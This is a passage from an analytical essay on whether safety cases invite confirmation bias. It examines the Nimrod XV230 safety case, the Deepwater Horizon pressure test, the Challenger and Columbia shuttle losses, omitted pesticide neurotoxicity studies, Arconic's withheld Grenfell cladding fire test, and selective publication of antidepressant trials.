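BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73 had both labels, so the groups overlapped, and between 40% and 70% of the hazards were unfinished.

Haste explains this better than confirmation bias does. Haddon-Cave wrote that BAE Systems had planned the work poorly, rushed it and cut corners. Engineers who had persuaded themselves that every danger was under control would probably have closed the hazards, but these engineers recorded that they had not. Haddon-Cave also found that at meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left unfinished. If he was right, the company decided to mislead its customer, and unconscious bias doesn't explain that.

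The customer could have discovered the problem by reading the reports. But the ministry's project team had put a fairly junior person in charge without enough supervision, and nobody there read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the most important meeting, and later approved the work without reading any of the reports. This was a more basic mistake than the one Leveson worries about, which is that reviewers read a safety argument with the same bias as its author. But the belief that the Nimrod was safe may still have made the reports seem not worth reading.

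The project team then had to deal with the hazards that BAE Systems had left open. The team rated H73 "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate and unrealistic. According to Army Technology, the team's leader, George Baber, later told the accident's investigators that an explosion in the compartment had been graded "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. This step looks the most like confirmation bias, because the team settled an unanswered question about a fire in favour of what everyone already believed. But the team also needed to finish the job, and rating the hazard "Tolerable" required the least work.

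The ministry's logistics organisation also had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004, people who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of their budgets. Haddon-Cave believed that these pressures led Baber and a colleague to give the safety case too little attention, though he did not excuse them for it. Managers under the same pressure could have neglected an analysis required by a prescriptive standard just as badly.

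### What Haddon-Cave blamed

In his summary, Haddon-Cave uses the words "primary responsibility" for three managers at BAE Systems, three members of the project team and two people at QinetiQ, and he holds them responsible for how they prepared or approved this particular safety case. He also says that the ministry's organisational problems played a major part in the accident. Leveson has said that the inquiry put primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases, but the summary does not support this. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, which would make little sense if he had thought safety cases themselves were the cause. Sujan and colleagues (2016) more accurately describe him as criticising poor safety case practices that encouraged people to tick boxes.

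But the Review also offers some support for Leveson's wider argument. Haddon-Cave called the ministry's safety case regime "ineffective and wasteful". In a list that the Military Aviation Authority reproduces, he complained that safety cases tended to produce the answer that the customer or designer wanted. He also called them self-fulfilling prophecies, because people argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe. This is almost exactly Leveson's objection, and he noted that such criticisms were not confined to the military. The claim that a good safety case would have saved XV230 also doesn't establish how often people manage to write a good one.

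He nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases and reforming them. He wanted the ministry to write them in-house, concentrate on the important dangers, and call them "Risk Cases" to remind people to manage risk rather than assume safety. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, he wanted the new documents to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. None of these principles directly requires an author to look for evidence of danger, although he separately called for a "Questioning Culture".

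The Military Aviation Authority still uses the term "safety case" and regards the approach as good practice. It also admits that safety cases are too often just collections of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to the claim of safety. Changing the instructions after the Nimrod accident evidently did not solve the problem everywhere.

### Why a late author has fewer choices

The Nimrod safety case was retrospective, meaning that engineers wrote it after the design was complete. Engineers begin a concurrent safety case at the start of a project and develop it along with the design. Tim Kelly of the University of York explained the difference in a 2008 article that the Military Aviation Authority summarises. If the author of a concurrent safety case discovers a serious problem, the designers can still change the system. The author of a retrospective one may have to recommend an expensive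 redesign or restrict how people use the system. Kelly warned that the author may instead write what he called an "apologetic safety case", which admits that something doesn't quite work as intended and then argues that it's OK.

The kettle shows how much timing matters. Suppose the maker discovers that the cut-out may not work with the lid open. While the kettle is still being designed, moving the sensor adds 10p to the cost of each one, or £50,000 for 500,000 kettles. Once all of them have been sold, a recall at £20 each would cost £10 million. If there is a 2% chance that the problem will cause £20 million of harm, the expected harm is £400,000, which is eight times the cost of changing the design but one twenty-fifth of the cost of the recall.

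Even an unbiased maker might therefore fix the problem early but not late, so accepting a fault in an old system is not in itself a sign of bias, especially if the system will soon be retired. But a maker facing a £10 million recall has much more reason to want the 2% to be wrong, and may stop looking once she has an estimate she finds acceptable. Estimates of the time left in service can also be wrong. The ministry had originally planned to retire this type of Nimrod in 2006, the year of the accident, but its replacement was late.

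Someone who writes a safety case after the design must also rely on whatever evidence has survived. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old equipment were often "archaeological exercises" in decades-old design documents and ignored wear and deterioration. The one real advantage of writing late is that the author can learn from years of use. The Nimrod had leaked fuel dozens of times, but the authors failed to make use of that evidence.

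### Late reviews that found problems

People can find serious problems in systems that are already in use. In 1998, eight years before the fire, an independent team reviewed the Nimrod fleet and reported low staffing, declining experience and a growing conflict between resources and demands. The team's task was to assess how well the RAF was maintaining and managing the aircraft, not to argue that they were safe. At a meeting two months later, its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment", according to notes quoted in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*. The review had not identified the danger from the hot duct, but Haddon-Cave thought its warnings were very prescient.

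Retrospective safety cases can also reveal problems. Britain's 1992 offshore regulations applied to platforms that were already operating, so the favourable consultants' review that Wilkinson quoted presumably reflects some retrospective cases. More recently, clinical teams wrote safety cases for existing ways of treating patients and often found problems that front-line staff could not solve. Some then used their safety cases to ask senior leaders for more support. These teams had a reason to report bad news, because it might get them the staff or equipment they needed, whereas the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had a reason to report that they had finished.

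These examples show that people can find faults even when they write the safety case after the design, but there are too few examples to tell how often this happens. It would be useful to know how many retrospective safety cases led somebody to modify or withdraw a system.

### Whether late writing is part of the method

Defenders of safety cases reply that writing one late is bad practice, not part of the method. Kelly made this point in his 2008 article, before Haddon-Cave published the Review. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) tells projects to begin the safety case in their formative stages. The ministry's guide *Safety Cases During the Project Life Cycle* says that early safety assessment should identify hazards so that the design can take them into account.

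This is a good reply for new systems, but it doesn't help with old ones. Regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002, decades after the first Nimrod entered service, so nobody could have written the Nimrod's safety case under those rules while it was being designed. Whenever a regulator introduces safety cases to an established industry, many of the first ones will be written after the design.

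The 2024 guidance also keeps part of the old assumption about service history. It says that for equipment already in use, most of the hazards, and "most likely all", should already have been identified and controlled. An author who believes this may not look hard for new ones. But the guidance also tells authors to review accidents, defects and anecdotal evidence, and to brainstorm possible hazards, any of which could have helped identify the Nimrod's hazards.

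Starting a safety case early doesn't guarantee an unbiased search for hazards either, since a designer can become attached to her design long before anyone builds it. Researchers could compare early and late safety cases by counting the serious hazards that each kind revealed and the changes that followed. They would need to count restrictions on use as well as design changes, because restricting use may be the only practical way to make a system safer once it has been designed.

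## Accident inquiries in which warning signs were explained away

The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case hardly looked for danger. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, a test repeatedly showed that the well was leaking, but the crew found reasons not to believe the result. Before both Space Shuttle accidents, engineers who were worried about a specific fault had to prove that it was dangerous. Nobody in the rig and Shuttle examples was writing a safety case, so they help to show how much of the problem comes from safety cases themselves.

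### The Deepwater Horizon pressure test

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig was about to leave a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Cement at the bottom of the well was meant to keep oil and gas out. The weight of the drilling mud also held them back, but the crew had to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater before leaving. They first ran a negative pressure test to check that the cement would hold without the extra weight.

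The crew pumped seawater into the upper part of the well and closed a rubber seal around the drill pipe, so the mud above the seal no longer pressed on the well. They then opened the top of the pipe to release the pressure, closed it again and watched the gauge. The pressure would stay at zero if the cement was sound, so a rise would mean that something was flowing into the well.

The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which Leveson advised, reconstructs the pressure readings in pounds per square inch (psi). The kill line is a second pipe between the rig and the well.

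| Time | What the crew did | What the gauges showed | What a sound well would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:53 p.m. | Closed the seal | Drill pipe at 2,325 | About 1,600 |
| 4:55 p.m. | Set both pipes to 1,250 and opened both to the well | Drill pipe at 1,400, kill line at 645 | Both at 1,250 |
| 4:58 p.m. | Released the pressure in the drill pipe | Fell only to 260, then rose to 1,262 | Stays at 0 |
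| 5:26 p.m. | Tried again after tightening the seal | Fell to 0, then rose to 773 | Stays at 0 |
| Later | Tried a third time | Fell to 0, then rose to 1,400 | Stays at 0 |
| Evening | Released the pressure in the kill line instead | Kill line at 0 for 30 minutes, drill pipe still at 1,400 | Both at 0 |

The crew's first explanation was reasonable. At about 5:10 they noticed fluid leaking down past the rubber seal, which could have accounted for the strange readings. They tightened the seal and tried again. If the leak had been the whole problem, the pressure would now have stayed at zero, but it rose. About 15 barrels of fluid also came out of the pipe. A simple calculation, which nobody had done, would have given an expected volume of three to five barrels.

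Their second explanation was much worse. Some experienced crew members suggested a "bladder effect", in which fluid outside the drill pipe squeezed it and raised the pressure inside. The investigators called the theory implausible on its face. It allowed the crew to disregard the pressure in the drill pipe, and BP's managers on the rig moved the test to the kill line. They had a respectable reason, because BP had told the regulator that it would use the kill line. According to court findings quoted in Morrow & Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II*, the managers declared the test a success at about 7:55 p.m. The well blew out that night, and 11 men died.

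The two pipes led into the same well, so they should have shown the same pressure. One read 1,400 and the other read zero, so the crew needed to find out which reading was wrong. The kill line may have been blocked, in which case it could have read zero however badly the cement was leaking. To separate the mud from the seawater, BP had used leftover material designed for plugging cracks in rock, which saved it the cost of disposing of the material as hazardous waste. The supplier had warned that the material could congeal in narrow openings.

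The men on the rig depended on this test for their lives, so it is hard to believe they knowingly passed a leaking well. They had reasons to expect good news, including a ceremony on board that day to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. The crew may not have understood the test well enough, since nobody had worked out what readings to expect. A shift change and a party of visiting executives had also crowded the control room, leaving standing room only. CSB (2016), a report by the US Chemical Safety Board, considers fatigue and distraction as possible influences, and uses the mismatch between the two pipes as a case study in non-technical skills.

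The pressures are known mostly from recorded data, but the evidence about what people were thinking is much weaker. Many of those involved died, and BP's two managers on the rig declined to speak to the commission's investigators, who had to rely partly on BP's notes from its own interviews with the managers.

### Challenger and the demand for proof

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would stiffen in the cold, seal too slowly and let hot gas escape. In a teleconference that evening, they advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the coldest O-ring temperature on any previous flight.

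Thiokol's engineers had some evidence that cold made the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets more likely to leak. After a flight at 53°F, Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had found a lot of black, sooty grease between the O-rings, where gas had leaked past the first one. But some gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Thiokol's staff left the call with NASA for about half an hour to confer, and a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then told NASA that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart soon after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

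Lund later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, that "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Normally, he said, Thiokol had to defend its claim that it was ready. This reversal matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because a launch that would normally be stopped then goes ahead.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of the six didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each seal had a one in six chance of failing, independently of the others. A prediction that a particular seal would fail would usually be wrong, but the chance that at least one would fail would be 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%. Someone who demanded proof that a seal would fail could therefore approve a launch that would probably end in disaster.

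Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy said he would not have launched against Thiokol's advice. The commission formally found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position on the O-rings at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that NASA appeared to require proof of danger, but that finding concerned ice on the launch pad, which did not cause the accident. The evidence that the burden of proof was reversed for the O-rings comes mainly from what Lund and Boisjoly said afterwards.

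Some of the people who approved the launch had no warning to explain away. The shuttle programme's director and the head of space flight at NASA headquarters testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

### Columbia and the foam

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, and its crew of seven died. NASA had originally required that the tank not shed debris. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam came off on most flights anyway, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat it as a maintenance problem. They called it "in-family", meaning they had seen it before and believed they understood it.

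Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, all of which landed safely. Those landings were less reassuring than they may have seemed. Even if each such loss had a one in seven chance of destroying the shuttle, six flights would all land safely about 40% of the time, since (6/7)⁶ ≈ 0.40.

After the sixth loss, in October 2002, NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to solve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. Managers declined and asked for a report on the cause instead. The report's deadline eventually slipped past Columbia's planned return.

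For the flight before Columbia's, NASA estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off that area. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) lists three mistakes in this estimate. It left out some known losses, treated flights without evidence of a loss as flights without a loss, and averaged the left side of the tank with the right. The board's later figures illustrate the effect of the last two mistakes. The board found seven losses, including Columbia's, on the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. Dividing by all 113 flights lowers the rate to 6%, and averaging that with the right side, where nobody had ever seen a loss, lowers it to 3%.

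While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers assessed the damage with a program called Crater. It predicted that the foam could have penetrated the heat shield. The team thought Crater overestimated damage and concluded that the shuttle could land, but they were uncertain and asked for pictures of the wing. Nobody passed on their request to the organisations that could have taken the pictures. The board found that managers required the engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, when pictures might have been the best way to prove it.

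### Probative blindness

Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people more confidence than its findings justify. The term applies only if somebody carried out the work, people expected to learn something about safety from it, and it didn't change what the organisation believed. It therefore doesn't cover skipping a test, or discovering a danger and choosing to ignore it.

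Sometimes safety work cannot detect the problem. In another of Rae and Alexander's examples, a manufacturer scanned every Boeing 787 battery for defects, but the scanner's resolution was too low to show some of those that mattered. In other cases, the work detects the problem, but people decide that the work is at fault. This happened twice on the Deepwater Horizon. Before the pressure test, three laboratory tests had found the cement mixture unstable, and each time people blamed the test. The results of a fourth arrived after the crew had pumped the cement into the well.

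The likelihood ratio from Nickerson's review helps show how a good test can become worthless. Suppose a sound well passes a pressure test 95% of the time and a leaking one 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the well is sound by 9.5. If the crew will try up to four times and accept any pass, a sound well will almost always get one, and a leaking well will get one with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, assuming the attempts are independent. A pass now multiplies the odds by only about 2.9. If the crew will explain away a fourth failure too, every well passes and the factor is 1, so the crew's verdict provides no information about the well, even though the gauge readings are as informative as before.

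Repeating a test is sometimes right, as it was after the crew found the leaking seal. They would have been better protected if they had written down beforehand which readings would count as a failure and what each new explanation predicted.

For Columbia, Rae and Alexander apply the term to several reviews of the foam and to the assessment made during the flight. The engineers who made that assessment became worried, but much of their uncertainty was lost as the results were passed up to the managers, who did not change their minds.

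The Challenger teleconference is a less clear example because it changed Thiokol's position, though in the wrong direction, and could have stopped the launch if Thiokol had held firm. The formal readiness reviews are a better example. Thiokol had certified in writing that its boosters were ready, and several inches of review paperwork for the flight did not mention the O-ring problem.

### What the inquiries say about safety cases

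The Deepwater Horizon crew explained away bad results even though nobody had told them to write an argument for safety, so a company cannot expect to get rid of confirmation bias just by abolishing safety cases. But Leveson claims that safety cases make the bias worse, and three accidents that happened without them can't refute that. The Shuttle is also an imperfect example of a system without safety cases, because contractors had to certify that their equipment was ready, which is much like having to argue that it is safe.

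The Challenger accident provides some support for using safety cases. If Lund was right, NASA went wrong when it stopped asking Thiokol to show that the boosters were safe and began asking it to show that they were unsafe. A safety case puts the burden of proof back on the developer. Leveson worries instead about what engineers look for once they have that burden. A company could address both concerns by telling its engineers to search for danger and refusing to operate the system until somebody has shown it to be safe. NASA did the reverse with Columbia, where the engineers had to find proof of danger and the mission continued by default.

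The accidents are also relevant to Leveson's view that a required process avoids confirmation bias. BP had written the kill-line test into its permit, and following the permit led the crew to the one gauge that read zero. A stricter rule requiring the pressure in both pipes to stay at zero might have prevented this.

### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators know which warnings mattered, so those warnings seem more obvious than they were at the time. On the evening before Challenger's launch, the leak on the flight at 75°F was a real reason to doubt that cold caused the leaks. Rae and Alexander acknowledge this problem, and also that someone who sincerely believes a system is safe may behave exactly like someone who knows the danger and neglects it. To infer beliefs from behaviour, they had to assume that people acted reasonably on what they believed, so their study can't show how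 often the real explanation was negligence. They also chose accidents in which beliefs about safety were already prominent in the story.

The Columbia board almost drew a false conclusion from a biased sample. Five of the seven known foam losses were on Columbia's flights, which at first looked like a pattern that NASA should have noticed. The board then found that it had usable pictures from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights but only 14 of Discovery's 30, and decided that the pattern probably came from having usable pictures of more Columbia flights.

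Accident inquiries have the same weakness on a larger scale. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 wells with leaking cement, each well will blow out if its crew explains away the failed pressure test. Ten wells will blow out if crews do this 1% of the time, and 500 will if they do it half the time. In both cases, investigators will find that the crew explained away a failed test before every blowout. They can describe in detail how it happened, but they cannot tell whether it is rare or routine, because nobody investigates the wells where the crew believed the gauge and repaired the cement.

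Rae and Alexander suspect that the conditions behind probative blindness are common, and propose studying how often ordinary safety work leads people to change a system's design or operation. A drilling company, for example, could search its records for every abnormal pressure-test reading, including those from wells that never had an accident, and count how often the crew stopped work, repeated the test or accepted an unchecked explanation.

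## Safety submissions compared with what the submitter knew

Accident investigators usually see a company's records only after a disaster. A better way to find out how often companies leave out bad results would be to compare ordinary applications for approval with everything the applicants knew. Outsiders can rarely do this, because each company keeps its own files. But sometimes a company has given fuller results to someone else, such as a regulator in another country.

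### Pesticide studies missing from European dossiers

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the European Union must submit a dossier of safety studies, most of which it has usually paid for. *What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) reported that a 2001 study of one form of the weedkiller glyphosate had never reached European regulators. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) looked for other studies that companies had given to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) but not to the EU, to see whether this was an isolated case.

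They chose studies of developmental neurotoxicity, meaning harm to the developing brain. In these studies, a laboratory gives rats daily doses of the pesticide during pregnancy and nursing. It then examines the offspring's brains and tests how the young rats move, learn, remember and react to sudden noises.

Mie and Rudén took most of their sample from four collections of studies that the EPA had received. They excluded pilot studies and studies of substances that had no use in farming or for which they could not get a European dossier, which left 35 studies. They looked for each study in the latest European dossier for the same substance. If it was missing, they searched the regulators' later reports to see whether the regulators had obtained it some other way.

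The dossiers omitted nine of the 35 studies (26%). Mie and Rudén found no justification for any of the omissions, although the rules require one.

| Substance | Company that paid for the study | What regulators found in the young rats | Effect on European decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | Syngenta | Delayed sexual development | Lower limits on exposure |
| Ethoprophos | Bayer | Males moved more, at every dose | Contributed to the refusal to renew approval |
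| Pymetrozine | Syngenta | Changes in brain measurements, at every dose | Contributed to an official hazard classification |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | Syngenta | Less movement at the two higher doses | Possible |
| Fluazinam | Ishihara Sangyo Kaisha | Lower weight gain, delayed sexual development | Possible |
| Fenamidone | Bayer | Lower weight gain at the highest dose | Possible |
| Pyridaben | Nissan Chemical | Lower weight at the two higher doses | Possible |
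| Fenamiphos | Bayer | Less activity of a blood enzyme at the highest dose | None |
| Buprofezin | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

This method cannot find a study that a company withheld from both regulators, so companies may have left out more than the nine. But the count also includes any study missing from the latest dossier, even if European reviewers had seen it before. They had considered the ethoprophos study in 2005, for example, but it was missing from the dossier that AMVAC submitted in 2016 after buying the product from Bayer. Mie and Rudén could not tell whether, in such cases, the original owner had failed to pass the study on or the new applicant had failed to submit it.

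They also don't report what the 26 disclosed studies found, so their results can't show that companies were more likely to omit unfavorable findings. Seven of the nine missing studies (78%) had affected a decision or could have. If the same was true of 20 of the 26 disclosed studies (77%), the companies would have been omitting studies without regard to the results. Regulators would still have too little evidence, but this would not be the selective reporting Leveson worries about.

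### Who decides whether a result matters

The companies denied breaking any rules. In its *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies*, Bayer says it applied for approval of ethoprophos and fenamiphos in 2002, before the missing studies were complete. It argues that after applying, it had to report new results only if they suggested that the substance might no longer meet the conditions for approval, and that these results did not suggest this. It also says it gave AMVAC all its studies in 2010. For fenamidone, Bayer says it told the European authorities that the study existed. Mie and Rudén say the study was not in the dossier and so was unavailable to the reviewers. Both statements could be true if Bayer mentioned the study without supplying it.

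Mie and Rudén argue instead that the law requires a dossier to include every study the company has conducted, whatever the result. According to VAN's *'Outrageous': MEPs condemn pesticide companies for withholding toxicity data* (2023), regulators told a European Parliament hearing that Bayer and Syngenta had breached their legal obligations, and the companies replied that they had provided all "relevant" studies. The European Commission also considered the omissions a breach, as Chemistry World's *Finding the line between commercially sensitive information and public and environmental protection* reports.

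A company can sincerely misjudge which results are "relevant". Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's reading of a study with a regulator's in six cases, and in four the regulator found harm at a lower dose. The laboratory that tested ethoprophos apparently did not conclude that the pesticide had affected behaviour, but the EPA's reviewers found extra movement at every dose. A company that relied on its laboratory's conclusion could honestly have decided that it had nothing to report.

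Part of this difference may come from regulators' caution, and regulators can also be wrong. But if the company submits the study, both sides can argue about it. Small effects may also become important when reviewers combine them with other evidence. European experts said that the effects of pymetrozine would probably not have led to a hazard classification individually, but together showed that it could harm development.

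These omissions count against Leveson's claim that a required process prevents developers from leaving out negative evidence. EU law prescribes many of the tests for pesticides and calls for a "full and unbiased report" of the studies conducted, yet nine studies were missing from the dossiers. She could reply that European rules require a study of developmental neurotoxicity only when other evidence suggests a possible danger. The omissions would then support her view that companies should have less choice about what to submit. They also show that regulators need some way to find out when a company has broken a rule.

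### A failed fire test and the certificate for Grenfell's cladding

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The fire spread so quickly mainly because of the building's cladding, which was made of Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE panels. Each panel had a 3 mm layer of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, compares what Arconic knew about these panels with what it told the body that certified them. The inquiry could do this because police had obtained documents from the company's offices in France.

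Builders could rivet flat panels to a frame, or have the panels folded into shallow trays called cassettes and hang these on rails. In December 2004, a French laboratory tested one version of each type for Arconic. The riveted panel, in Test 5A, appeared to achieve class B on a European scale that runs from A1 (best) to F. In Test 5B, the cassette gave off so much heat that the laboratory stopped the test after 850 seconds. The laboratory reported that this result could not be used for a classification but gave an idea of how the product would behave in a fire.

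Grenfell Tower had cassette panels. Claude Wehrle, a technical manager at Arconic, wrote in a 2016 email that the company had passed by "arranging" the system, so the earlier result for riveted panels may also have been too favourable.

To sell the panels for British housing, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body that assesses building products. On the application form of February 2007, the BBA asked for all relevant data from the previous three years. Both French tests fell within that period, but Arconic listed only British tests of a different, fire-retardant version. In March Arconic signed a contract requiring it to disclose any available test data. In May the BBA asked for fire results for the standard panel. Wehrle sent Test 5A, described it as "the fire reaction certificate for our product", and did not mention Test 5B.

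The BBA issued the certificate in January 2008. It covered riveted panels and cassettes without distinguishing between them, and in it the BBA wrote that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". Class 0 was a British fire rating that the government's guidance accepted for cladding on tall buildings. The BBA had no test showing that the standard panel met Class 0 in either form. BBA witnesses said the wording reflected guidance that accepted either Class 0 or European class B. The BBA could also have noticed the gap itself, since the French report on the riveted panel limited class B to riveted panels.

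Later tests confirmed the danger. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* reports that the cassette failed again in 2011 and that in January 2014 Arconic rated both forms of the panel class E. In April 2014, Arconic's British sales representative sent the 2008 certificate to the company installing Grenfell's cladding.

### Arconic's explanations

Wehrle told the inquiry in a written statement that everyone at Arconic had been puzzled by Test 5B and had treated it as a rogue result. They expected cassettes to perform better than riveted panels because cassettes had fewer exposed edges. The inquiry replied that folding a panel into a cassette requires cutting grooves in the aluminium, which exposes more of the plastic. Cassettes also tend to trap molten plastic.

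An unexpected failure can be a fluke, but Arconic should have become much less confident in the cassettes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it was 90% sure they were as good as the riveted panels. Suppose also that a good cassette would fail this badly 5% of the time and a dangerous one 90% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the cassettes were good would be

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 33%

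The obvious next step was to test another cassette, and the European procedure normally required at least three specimens. Arconic did no further tests on cassettes at the time and told customers that the panel was class B whichever way they attached it.

Wehrle also argued that a test of a single specimen was not a valid classification, and that the BBA could have asked for more information. But the contract did not limit disclosure to valid classifications, and the BBA could hardly have asked about the test because it did not know about it. Arconic argued more broadly that designers were responsible for choosing suitable materials. The inquiry partly agreed, but noted that designers relied on the certificate for the information Arconic had withheld.

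The inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the result from the BBA. Claude Schmidt, who gave evidence for the company, rejected the word "deliberate". Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 24* reports that he accepted that sending only Test 5A could be seen as a "misleading half truth". Wehrle refused to give evidence in person, citing a French law that restricts disclosure to foreign proceedings, so the inquiry never heard his answer to the accusation of dishonesty. But it is hard to explain as unconscious bias that he once told a colleague the cassette's failure to reach class B was something "we have to keep VERY CONFIDENTIAL", as Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap module two* reports.

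The inquiry found systematic dishonesty at Arconic and at two insulation makers, Celotex and Kingspan, according to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for 'systematic dishonesty' by inquiry report*. The inquiry examined these three companies because of a fire, so its findings don't show how many other manufacturers hide failed tests.

### Antidepressant trials

The BBA certified Arconic's panels without seeing the failed test. With antidepressants, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had all the results, but doctors reading medical journals saw only some of them. A company that wants the FDA to approve a new drug must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the agency. Researchers can therefore use the FDA's files as a nearly complete list of trial results and count those missing from the journals.

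In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared FDA reviews with journal publications for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that they provided good evidence that the drug worked. All but one of those 38 appeared in journals, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a later critique of the research on these drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 23 of the 74 trials did not appear in journals, so 22 of the 36 trials that were not positive must have gone unpublished.

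The share of positive trials was 51% in the FDA's files (38 of 74) but 73% among the published trials (37 of 51). Some articles also presented a disappointing trial as a success, which made the journals even more misleading. Depending on the drug, the benefit calculated from the FDA's data was 10% to 41% smaller than that calculated from the published articles.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013. It counted a trial as transparently reported if a published article agreed with the FDA's conclusion.

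| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials transparently reported | 11% | 47% (7 of 15) |
| Amount by which journals exaggerated the benefit, in standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.05 |

All 15 positive trials of the newer drugs were transparently reported. The companies had become more open about their failures, but the journals still made the newer drugs look about 20% more effective than the FDA's data showed (0.29 standard deviations better than placebo instead of 0.24).

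Turner and colleagues compared only what the FDA's files and the journals reported about how well the drugs worked, not about their safety. Their results also can't show that companies would mislead a regulator as readily as they misled doctors, since the FDA was going to see the results anyway. But they do compare favourable and unfavourable results from the same companies, which the pesticide study does not. The difference in publication, 37 of 38 favourable trials against 14 of 36 unfavourable ones, is far too large to be an accident.

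### Registering a test before it starts

The dossiers Mie and Rudén examined and Arconic's contract both came with a duty to disclose. Neither duty was enough, because the recipients didn't know which tests had taken place. Registration addresses this problem by requiring researchers to enter a clinical trial in a public database before it begins, so anyone can see if the results are missing. Rules introduced in 2005 required registration, and a 2007 American law also required companies to report the results.

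The improvement Turner and colleagues found in the newer trials may be partly due to these rules. But the newer trials were about three times as large as the older ones, and companies may be more inclined to publish a large trial whatever it finds. Turner and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations.

Their list of trials gives a registry number for each newer trial that had one, which allows a rough check of whether registration gets negative trials published. Eight of the 15 negative trials had a number, and all eight reached a journal, although registration did not prevent the articles from misreporting two of them. Only one of the seven trials without a number was published. We would expect this difference if registration works, but five of the six unpublished trials were of the same drug, vilazodone, so the habits of the companies developing it could also explain the difference.

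Since March 2021, the EU has required companies to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of new pesticide studies before or when the studies start. Mie and Rudén think this effectively prevents companies from hiding new studies, provided that regulators enforce it. But the rule does not cover older studies, which will remain the main evidence for many years. Of 318 approved substances they counted, only four had first been approved in the previous five years.

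Regulators can look for older studies by comparing their files with those of other regulators. Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, said in *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products* (2023) that companies should generally submit all available studies, and that it already checks American assessments for missing ones. This check has not always found studies in time. Germany led the European assessment of pymetrozine, but a study completed in 2003 was not available for EFSA's evaluation in 2014.

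Mangas, Spilioti and colleagues (2025), in *European Food Safety Authority database for in vivo developmental neurotoxicity studies*, have since made such checks easier by entering 104 studies from the EPA's reviews into a public database. They built it mainly to help scientists judge newer tests that use cells instead of live animals, but an assessor could also use it to see whether a dossier is missing a study. It cannot be used to find studies that no regulator received. To find those, Mie and Rudén suggest using the lists of studies that official inspectors already examine when they visit testing laboratories.

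The same idea might have exposed Arconic's failed test. The French laboratory and the BBA belonged to a group of certification bodies that accepted one another's data. If the BBA had asked the laboratory for a list of every fire test on the panels, it would have learned about Test 5B without relying on Arconic.

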